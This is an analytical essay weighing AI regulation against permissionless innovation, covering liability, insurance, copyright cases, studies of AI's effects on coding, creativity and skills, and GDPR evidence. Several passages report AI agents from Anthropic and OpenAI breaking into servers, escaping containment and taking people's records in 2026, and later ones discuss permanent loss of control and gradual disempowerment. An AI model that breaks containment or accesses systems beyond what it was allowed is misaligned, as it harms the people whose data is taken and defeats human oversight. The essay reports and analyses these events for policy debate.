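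23andMe's product was already on sale when the regulator stepped in, so the company could complain and its customers knew what they had lost. If the company had needed approval before selling its first kit, there might have been no one to complain. This is why opponents object more to prior approval than to rules that apply after release.

But nobody sees the disasters that rules prevent, either. If testing stops a model that would have caused a blackout, the company can present the delay as pure waste because the blackout never happened. Some harms that do happen also go unnoticed, as two of the break-ins by Anthropic's models did until the company contacted the victims.

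Unseen losses can also be large or small. A blocked model might have led to a new antibiotic or to a slightly better spelling checker. Researchers can estimate these losses by comparing places and periods with stricter and looser rules, as studies of medicines and privacy law have tried to do. Without such comparisons, it makes sense to require regulators to look for unseen losses, but there is little basis for assuming that they outweigh the harm a rule prevents.

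### When an error can't be undone

Trial and error works if people survive the error, learn from it and can stop whatever caused it. Most AI applications meet these conditions. If a tutoring program teaches fractions badly, the school can drop it. A developer that offers a model through its own website can withdraw it within hours.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it, so open-weight release gives outside inventors the most freedom and makes mistakes the hardest to correct. This doesn't settle whether a given model should be open, but it is a reason to test it more thoroughly before publishing it.

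Early aviation is also an imperfect comparison. Crashes mostly killed people who had chosen to fly, left wreckage that engineers could study, and didn't make further crashes more likely. The people whose records AI agents took in 2026 had not agreed to the risk. After enough crashes, governments required aircraft makers to get approval before selling a new design, which is the comparison Amodei uses.

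Thierer accepts that some technologies, such as uranium and bazookas, are too dangerous for trial and error. He gives five conditions under which precaution may make sense. The table applies these conditions to two dangers from frontier AI.

| Thierer's condition | Break-ins by AI agents, as in 2026 | Permanent loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | Yes, several have happened | Experts disagree widely |
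| Tangible | Partly: real losses, but no reported physical damage | Yes |
| Immediate | Yes | Nobody knows when, if ever |
| Irreversible | Partly: companies can rebuild servers but not recover secrets | Yes, by definition |
| Catastrophic | Not so far | Probably |

Neither danger meets all five conditions, so a strict reading would rule out precaution against both. That seems defensible for the break-ins, since existing law and better containment may be enough. It is hard to accept for permanent loss of control, because a disaster that is unlikely in any one year can still be worth preventing, just as a house is worth insuring. If we wait until such a danger is immediate, it could also be too late for anyone to stop it.

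Opponents reasonably reply that safety itself depends on trial and error. OpenAI learned how its containment could fail only when it did, and Anthropic found its own breaches because OpenAI's had come to light. A company that never runs a powerful model will not learn how to control one. Amodei argues similarly against a complete halt. This reasoning supports building and testing such models under close supervision, but it doesn't justify skipping the supervision.

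### Damage larger than the company

The last step in the opponents' argument, leaving harm to liability, is the easiest to challenge with numbers, because a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and its next model has a 2% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage to outsiders. A $5 billion precaution would cut that chance to 1%. The expected damage would fall by 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so society would gain far more than the precaution costs. But the company's own expected loss would fall by only 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, so it would save money by skipping the precaution. Under liability alone, it would have a financial reason to spend the $5 billion only if it had at least $500 billion to lose.

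Lawyers call someone who cannot pay damages "judgment-proof". *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services that draws on the work of the law professor Steven Shavell, finds this problem especially acute among start-ups. They can serve thousands of users with few staff and little money, and they often limit their liability in their terms of service. The small firms that permissionless innovation is supposed to protect are therefore often the least able to pay for a mistake, though their mistakes will usually be smaller.

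Insurance could fill the gap, because an insurer that would have to pay has a reason to demand precautions. So far the cover is small. Insurance Journal (October 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. One source put the figure much lower, and all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the copyright claims the company faced. OpenAI had by then raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). In the example above, an insurer with $300 million at stake would gain $3 million from the precaution, so it would be unlikely to insist that the company spend $5 billion on it.

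*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines what it would take for insurers to make AI companies safer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't fund the paper. Insurance can make a company careless because someone else pays for the damage, so it helps only if insurers monitor the companies they cover closely enough to outweigh that effect. Trout expects the largest benefit for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because dissatisfied customers already put pressure on a company whose product fails. He recommends a compulsory scheme limited to catastrophic risks and run by one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the AI developers it covers. He thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear without a law.

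Mandatory insurance would bring back much of what opponents wanted to avoid, because if only one insurer offered cover, it could stop a model by refusing it. Opponents may still prefer an insurer to a government agency, because an insurer loses money both when it is too lax and when it turns away safe customers. Either would find it hard to set the price. EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, and Lorica doubts that a market can work until somebody solves that problem.

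Some companies also want less liability. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people could sue AI developers over the worst disasters. According to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, these include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of $1 billion or more. A developer that had published safety and transparency reports would be protected even if it had been careless, as long as it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million, so it would apply to the largest developers.

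The bill would at least reward companies for publishing how they manage risk. But the argument for permissionless innovation fails if the government neither restricts companies beforehand nor makes them pay for harm afterwards.

### A few developers and millions of users

Supporters of limits reject the charge that they are suppressing creativity. They argue that Amodei's principles would bind a handful of companies, and that novelists and start-ups could keep using the models they have.

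FEE's essay includes Hayek's answer, written more than sixty years earlier. He argued that a freedom used by one person in a million may matter more to society than one that everybody uses, because everybody can benefit from what that person discovers. A restriction can therefore harm a whole society even if most of its members never notice it. On this view, a novelist loses something when an engineer she will never meet has to stop work, because she could have used the engineer's next model.

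Hayek is right that the number of people a rule binds is a poor measure of the loss it causes. But the same reasoning applies to danger, because one company's mistake can affect everybody. The loss to users depends on whether the rule cancels a model or postpones it. Even on Häggström's assumptions, the legal waiting period would delay progress by 12 to 18 months in all. A patient with a fatal disease could die because of that delay. Most people who write, draw or program would keep the tools they have and get a better one later. Users would lose far more from a permanent ban on superintelligence, if superintelligence could be made safe.

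Opponents also answer that narrow rules tend to spread. A fixed threshold can come to cover more companies without any new legislation. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run of 10²⁶ operations that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years, and a fairly ordinary company could cross a threshold meant for the largest ones. Revenue thresholds such as the $500 million in California's SB 53 reduce this problem, but Frazier reports that start-ups dispute whether they are spared. An agency that can lengthen a waiting period could do so for reasons that have little to do with safety.

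Limits don't inevitably spread. California's governor vetoed the demanding SB 1047, and the state then adopted the much milder SB 53. Congress could also make a law expire after, say, three years, and require a new vote before its rules applied to smaller companies. That would address much of the worry about spreading, but not the objection that the original rule was a mistake.

### Creating as a right

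Some opponents would reject limits even if the benefits of those limits outweighed the harms. They see making something as an exercise of freedom, like writing or worship, and think the government needs a strong justification for interfering with it, whether or not the result is useful. Hayek instead valued freedom for what unknown people might do with it. He wrote that people do not have a claim to freedom because they enjoy doing particular things or because their happiness depends on it. A critic can answer Hayek by showing that a certain experiment is likely to do more harm than good, but that alone would not answer someone who thinks people have a right to create.

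The main weakness of the rights argument is that the freedom to create has never included a freedom to put others at unlimited risk. A chemist may not store explosives in a block of flats, however original her research. Defenders of the right can reply that almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so a government allowed to forbid anything risky could forbid almost anything. But they too have to say how much risk is enough to justify a limit.

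In the United States, some opponents base this argument on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Libertarians at the Cato Institute treat AI tools and their output as protected expression. There is some precedent for this view in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), where a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A rule that requires approval before a company publishes a model could therefore resemble censorship before publication, which American courts are especially reluctant to allow.

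Courts have also limited free-speech protection for software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. These cases suggest that a law against models expressing certain opinions would be hard to defend in court, while a law against agents breaking into servers would not. A rule on publishing an open-weight model's parameters falls somewhere between the two, and courts have not yet settled whether it would be allowed.

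Montana has gone furthest in writing such a right into law. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on 16 April 2025. Under the act, state and local authorities may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that this standard is strict scrutiny, the toughest test in American constitutional law. The act defines computing resources broadly to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning.

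The act also leaves the state considerable room to regulate. It lists several interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with the nuisance that data centres cause their neighbours. The list is open-ended, so a court could add the prevention of a catastrophe. Organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy, but only after they start using the system. The act does not weaken copyright or patents, so it gives developers no new right to a novelist's books.

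A frontier developer with a data centre in Montana could use the act to challenge a state waiting period, and the state would have to show that no milder measure would work. But a later legislature could amend or repeal the act. It also binds only Montana's state and local authorities and expressly leaves federal law alone, so it would not block Amodei's five principles if Congress enacted them all.

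## Does AI increase people's creative power or weaken it?

Opponents of limits assume AI adds to what people can make, while many writers and artists assume it takes something away from them. Researchers have begun to test both beliefs by counting what people produce with AI, comparing how varied their ideas are, and checking what they can still do without it afterward. Most of these studies used models much less capable than today's best, and few followed anyone for more than a few months.

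### More code, but not much more software

The best evidence on output comes from software, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves dated records. Programmers make commits (saved batches of changes), then pull requests (finished work submitted for colleagues to check), and eventually releases (published, numbered versions of the program).

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that finish a task alone.

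| What developers produced | Amount after adopting all the tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This low value means that neither can easily replace the other. At 0, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions.

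A simplified example shows how much 0.25 restricts the gain. Suppose a program needs code, *c*, and human checking, *h*, which matter equally and both start at 1. Output is then

(½ × *c*⁻³ + ½ × *h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and the amount of checking stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%.

The number of new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. A 30% rise in releases is still a large gain, and someone who writes a program for twenty friends has made something even if total app use barely changes.

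In June 2025 one company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate is that AI use raised each developer's output by 46%, with the rest of the rise due to other causes. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

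The company handled the extra code by having people check less of it. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. Developers undid changes no more often than before, which is reassuring, but that measure misses slow damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands any more.

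Other estimates of the effect on programmers vary widely. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. METR (2026) repeated that experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers were 18% faster with AI and 47 new ones were 4% faster, but both results were compatible with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, so METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,000 developers published in *Science*, put the rise in code contributions at only 3.6%. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, the least experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones.

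Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that average ratings and sales ranks got worse over those years, though the number of modestly popular books rose. They estimate that readers gained only a little from the AI books.

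### Science, and the enzyme dispute

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. This may be partly because ambitious or well-funded scientists adopt new tools sooner. The study also found that science as a whole covered a slightly narrower range of topics, because AI-assisted work moved towards areas that already had plenty of data.

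*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more encouraging. It links AI use to more novel and more widely cited papers, especially when researchers adapted AI to their field instead of using it as a ready-made tool. The two findings are compatible. AI may help a biologist with a good protein database write a more original paper, while fewer of her colleagues study uncatalogued organisms.

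Publication counts don't show who had the idea for a discovery, a question that led to a dispute in autumn 2026. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked it to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, and one of them found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Bacteria carry a similar pattern in CRISPR, a defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said that its scientists had given only high-level direction.

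Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had found the pattern more than a year earlier but had not published it, and had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre fears that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used his work.

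If Anthropic is right, its agents found in a day something that took a specialist team far longer, although the team was doing much more than searching a database. Mestre fears that the model instead passed on an idea that belonged to its users. An independent examiner with access to the training data could probably determine whether it did. Anthropic has also not described its exact prompts, so it is hard to judge how much its scientists steered the search.

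The scientific value of the discovery is also uncertain. Nobody knows yet what the system does, and Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the work has not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, described the work as "genuinely intriguing" in a statement that Anthropic released.

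A similar argument arose when OpenAI claimed to have solved a long-standing mathematical problem and a leading mathematician said he had been working towards a solution with the company's AI for some time. Researchers who expect an AI company to beat them to their own results may stop using its tools for unpublished work, or stop sharing early findings with anyone, either of which would make science less productive.

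### Better stories that resemble one another

In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories, some without help and some with up to five ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more novel and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers improved most. But the AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another than the unassisted ones were.

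Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Epitome* (2025) repeated the experiment in Chinese, and AI again helped individual writers but made their texts 9 to 11% more similar. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI help raised creativity scores by 0.27 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 61% of unassisted people. Laypeople gained most, while academics and business professionals showed no clear gain. The diversity of ideas fell by 0.86 standard deviations, a much larger change, but this figure comes from only six experiments with 1,017 people.

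*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that diversity keeps falling as more people in a group use the same AI agent. Small experiments may therefore understate how much diversity falls when millions of people use one chatbot.

AI's effect on creative power depends partly on how people use it. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, a preprint, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some took ideas from AI, and others wrote their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. The researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it was to the average of the others. Higher scores mean the metaphors were more alike.

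| Average similarity | Without AI | AI supplied ideas | AI only polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

When people thought of their own metaphors, the metaphors stayed almost as varied, but AI made the wording of their explanations more alike. Non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers when working alone, but that advantage nearly vanished when AI supplied the ideas. Readers gave higher ratings to individual writers who had used AI's ideas, so writers who want to impress readers have a reason to use them, even though this makes everyone's work more alike.

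Rewarding originality can partly correct this. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Among participants with AI, those who could win a bonus for originality wrote more varied texts than those who could win one for quality. The originality group still used the chatbot but copied less from it. The difference in variety was statistically significant only in the larger trial, and even there the texts were less varied than those written without AI. Participants with more experience of AI relied on it more and produced more similar work, so practice with the tools may not solve the problem.

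Developers can also change the tools. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), stories were as varied as those written without AI when the AI ideas came from several different personas.

Average similarity doesn't measure how many new ideas a society produces. If three times as many people write stories, there could be more unusual ones even if the typical story is more conventional. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI?*, a study of digital art, found that creators who adopted image generators contributed novel ideas faster than those who didn't. At first a small group produced most of the new ideas, but after open models appeared, a wider range of people did.

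This research gives little support to limits on the most advanced models, because the loss of variety appeared with GPT-4 and other ordinary chatbots that such limits would leave on sale. The digital art study supports the case for open models with some evidence that wide access spreads creative work among more people, but it does not show whether a given open model is safe.

### What people can do without the tool

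AI could raise what people produce today while leaving them less able to work without it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Over four 90-minute sessions, pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their notes and textbooks. All then took an exam without AI. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those who had practised without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. Those who had used the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam.

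Both chatbots ran on the same model, so the harm came from letting pupils ask for the answer. Pupils took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the study shows that they learned less that day but does not show that they were worse at mathematics a year later.

There is less evidence about professionals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

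A fall of six percentage points matters because doctors could miss growths they would once have removed. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use or avoid AI. The centres also carried out more colonoscopies after the tool arrived, so tired doctors or different patients might explain part of the fall. A trial that followed doctors for several years, with some never using AI, would be much more informative.

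Two Anthropic researchers, Shen and Tamkin (2026), had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar coding library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish significantly sooner. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write all the code. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it has little reason to invent this result, but the sample was small and a same-day quiz doesn't measure lasting skill.

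AI can also teach. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 physics students at Harvard one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in an ordinary interactive class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players who improved with AI feedback, though their opening moves became more alike.

Losing a skill matters little if the tool that replaces it is always available and rarely wrong, which is why few people regret forgetting how to do long division. It matters more when a person's job is to catch the tool's mistakes. The software studies suggest that human checking already limits what AI can deliver. If programmers who rely on AI become worse at judging code, checking will limit it further unless AI also takes over the judging. One of METR's participants compared working without AI to walking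 across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This describes a preference and doesn't prove lost ability, but people who avoid working without AI will get less practice at it.

### Who owns the raw material?

Many authors see restricting AI companies as a way to protect human creation. They object that developers copied their books to build a product that competes with them. American developers mostly defend themselves with fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

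The main rulings of 2025 reached different conclusions on fair use. In February, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a judge rejected a fair use defence by a company that had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool, though the tool did not generate text. In June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The settlement compensated authors for piracy but did not give them a right to refuse future training.

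Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour because the 13 authors who sued had not presented enough evidence of harm. But he suggested that other authors might win by proving market dilution, in which AI produces so many competing books that human authors sell fewer, even if no AI book copies theirs. Alsup had thought this argument no different from complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a child who learns to write cannot turn out endless competing books. Both were trial court decisions, which other judges need not follow.

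*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) now provides evidence of dilution. It analysed the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon and published between January 2023 and March 2026. In 20% of the books, an AI detector flagged more than a quarter of the text. These books earned 11% of revenue in their first months on sale. Such books' share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. None of the books included a statement telling readers whether they contained AI text.

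The number of novels in the sample that sold in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. These figures exaggerate the fall in revenue per novel, because the sample starts with books published in 2023 and most novels sell less as they age. Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, over the same period after each book's release. Among novels without any AI text, average revenue fell between the 2023 and 2025 books in seven of eight genres. It rose 35% in the genre covering fantasy and horror, which AI reached last.

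This is good evidence that human authors earn less per book in genres where AI has spread. It does not prove that AI is the cause, since interest in romance or crime may have cooled for other reasons, and AI detectors make mistakes. The sales data also came from one of the five largest publishers, which has an interest in the answer. Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors had published more books since chatbots arrived without cutting back on books they wrote without AI. Human writing had therefore not collapsed by 2025, although falling pay could still drive people out of writing later.

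Forecasts of lost income are less reliable than sales records. A study for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect authors' royalties, predicted in December 2024 that music creators would have 24% of their income at risk by 2028 and film and television creators 21%. It put the total loss over five years at €22 billion. CISAC's members would collect money from any licensing scheme, so the forecast comes from an interested party, and it can't yet be checked against creators' actual income.

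Protection can also go too far. Copyright covers an author's expression but not ideas or styles, so a novelist can learn from the detective stories she has read. If courts treat dilution as an injury, established authors could sue over competition itself, including competition from new authors who write with AI. Requiring developers to license every book would burden small developers most, and publishers with large catalogues might collect most of the payments while individual novelists receive very little.

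Authors can fairly reply that a company with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on chips can pay for books too. A rule that required payment but gave no author a veto would address much of each side's concern, because developers could train on everything and authors would share in the proceeds. The rule's weak point is the price, since authors would get only a token sum if it were too low, and only the largest developers could pay if it were too high.

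In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that American copyright requires a human author, so a picture made entirely by a machine cannot be copyrighted. The US Copyright Office does not consider a prompt alone enough for copyright, but it protects what a person adds, selects or rearranges. This gives people who use AI a legal reason to keep contributing something of their own, since a designer who relies only on prompts may be unable to stop rivals from copying the result.

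### Losing influence without an accident

People could lose more to AI than sales or skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe in which humanity permanently loses control over its future. This could happen even if every model does exactly what its users ask, without the rebellions or escapes that worry safety researchers.

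The argument starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures have always needed people. Employers need workers, so workers can bargain. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep citizens fairly content. Culture needs people to write songs and pass on ideas, which keeps it roughly suited to human life. If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Anyone who refuses to switch falls behind competitors who have switched, as in the race between laboratories. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can lobby governments that no longer rely on taxes from wages.

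The software company that He and colleagues studied is a small example. Its managers had a sensible reason to let AI check more of the code, and within ten months people were commenting on a much smaller share of the changes. No one decided that people should stop understanding the product. But the managers could reverse the change at any time, and Kulveit and colleagues need to show that society as a whole could not.

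*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs a defence, because building better models takes chip factories, power stations, investors and customers with money to spend. If large numbers of people lost their income, demand could collapse, or angry voters could stop the building of data centres, long before people lost control for good.

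Another objection comes from the productivity studies. If code and human judgement are as hard to substitute for each other as Demirer and colleagues estimate, cheaper code makes good judgement more valuable and gives people who have it more bargaining power. However, their estimate is based on the tools of 2022 to 2026, while Kulveit and colleagues are worried about systems that could replace judgement too.

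Citizens can also vote, tax AI companies and share out the money, and many own shares in those companies through their pensions. Supporters of the argument answer that these powers work only if people use them while institutions still need their cooperation, and that a slow decline never brings a moment when everyone agrees to act. Shareholders may also collect dividends without any say in what the company does.

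Capability thresholds and safety tests would do little against this danger, because even obedient and harmless models could cause it. Slower development would give workers and governments more time to adapt, but it would not change the incentive to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues call for comprehensive regulation, international coordination and much better data. The data are the easiest of these to get, because economists already publish two relevant figures. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, wages should make up a smaller share of national income as AI spreads, and taxes on people's work should make up a smaller share of government revenue.

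## What has regulation done to innovation so far?

Economists have tried to measure how much regulation reduces innovation, mostly by studying laws on privacy, employment and medicines. They have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the law, which nobody can observe. If a country's companies launch fewer products after it passes a law, the law may be responsible, but so may a recession or a change in what customers want.

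Forecasts are much easier to find than measurements. Companies and campaign groups publish them while legislators are still deciding, when a forecast can change the result, and few people have a reason to pay for a check afterwards. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later measurements for 28 rules, most of them American rules on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. But costs were often overestimated because the rules achieved less than planned, so the forecasts of the benefits were probably too high as well.

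Researchers usually estimate a law's effect by comparing a group that the law covers with a similar group that it doesn't, before and after the law. Suppose investors make 100 deals a month in Europe and 100 in America. After a new European law, they make 90 in Europe and 110 in America. European deals have fallen by 18% relative to American ones, since 90/110 is 0.82. But Europe has lost only 10% of its deals, and if investors moved those ten deals to America, the total number of deals hasn't changed.

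### Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts how companies use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Opponents of AI regulation cite it more often than any other example, partly because two groups of economists found large losses.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They reasoned that developers launch an app only if they expect it to earn more than it costs to make, and that the GDPR raised that cost and reduced income from targeted advertising. When the law took effect, over a third of available apps disappeared and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

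Nobody can reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the missing apps probably included some good ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law would eventually reduce the app market's value to users by 32%. Hayek and Thierer had this kind of unseen loss in mind. Apps also became less intrusive after the law, but this partly continued an earlier trend.

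Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, think Google caused much of the drop by removing outdated apps. It announced the removals in late 2017, and in 2018 it carried out its first large clean-up in ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, showed no comparable drop. Europe also brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, which makes it harder to see why a European law would drive out a third of the world's apps.

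The comparison with Apple is imperfect because the GDPR also covers iPhone apps, and Apple's yearly fee had already driven out neglected apps, leaving fewer for the law to push out. Even so, it is hard to attribute the disappearance of a third of all apps to the GDPR. The law is a more plausible cause of the fall in new apps, though Google's stricter reviews may account for part of it. The most useful evidence may be a 2019 survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's clean-up does not explain these answers, and the true effect may be larger because the survey missed developers who had gone out of business.

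The second group studied investors. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared deals in European technology ventures with deals elsewhere. The number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, which published the final version. The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data and 34% for early-stage deals.

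American companies received a large tax cut in January 2018, which might have made American ventures more attractive at about the same time. But the researchers got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, and the larger fall among data-heavy ventures is what one would expect if the GDPR was responsible. The main limit is that their data end in April 2019, 11 months after the law began to apply, and the effect was already weaker in the second half of that period. Wagman acknowledged support from Data Catalyst, a technology policy group, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation but not to disregard the result.

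Advocates have since overstated the number. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) says that venture capital investment in European technology firms has fallen by 26% relative to the United States since the GDPR. If the number comes from Jia and colleagues, ITIF has presented a fall in the number of deals over 11 months as a fall in investment over seven years. ITIF also cites a gap of $1.21 trillion between American and European venture investment from 2015 to 2024, but three of those years came before the GDPR. Venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States over the past decade, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. The GDPR can't explain the gap that existed before it.

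A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), points to a narrower effect. It compares industries that handle a lot of personal data with industries that don't, in Europe and the United States, before and after the law. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European partner fell by 19.2%. Americans also became less likely to lead a round. A lead investor usually assesses the start-up and organises the other investors, so Europe may have lost experienced investors as well as money.

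### The fiftieth employee

Many French labour rules apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied how these rules affect firms approaching that size. They found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. When demand for their products rises, firms just under 50 employees also respond with much less innovation than other firms.

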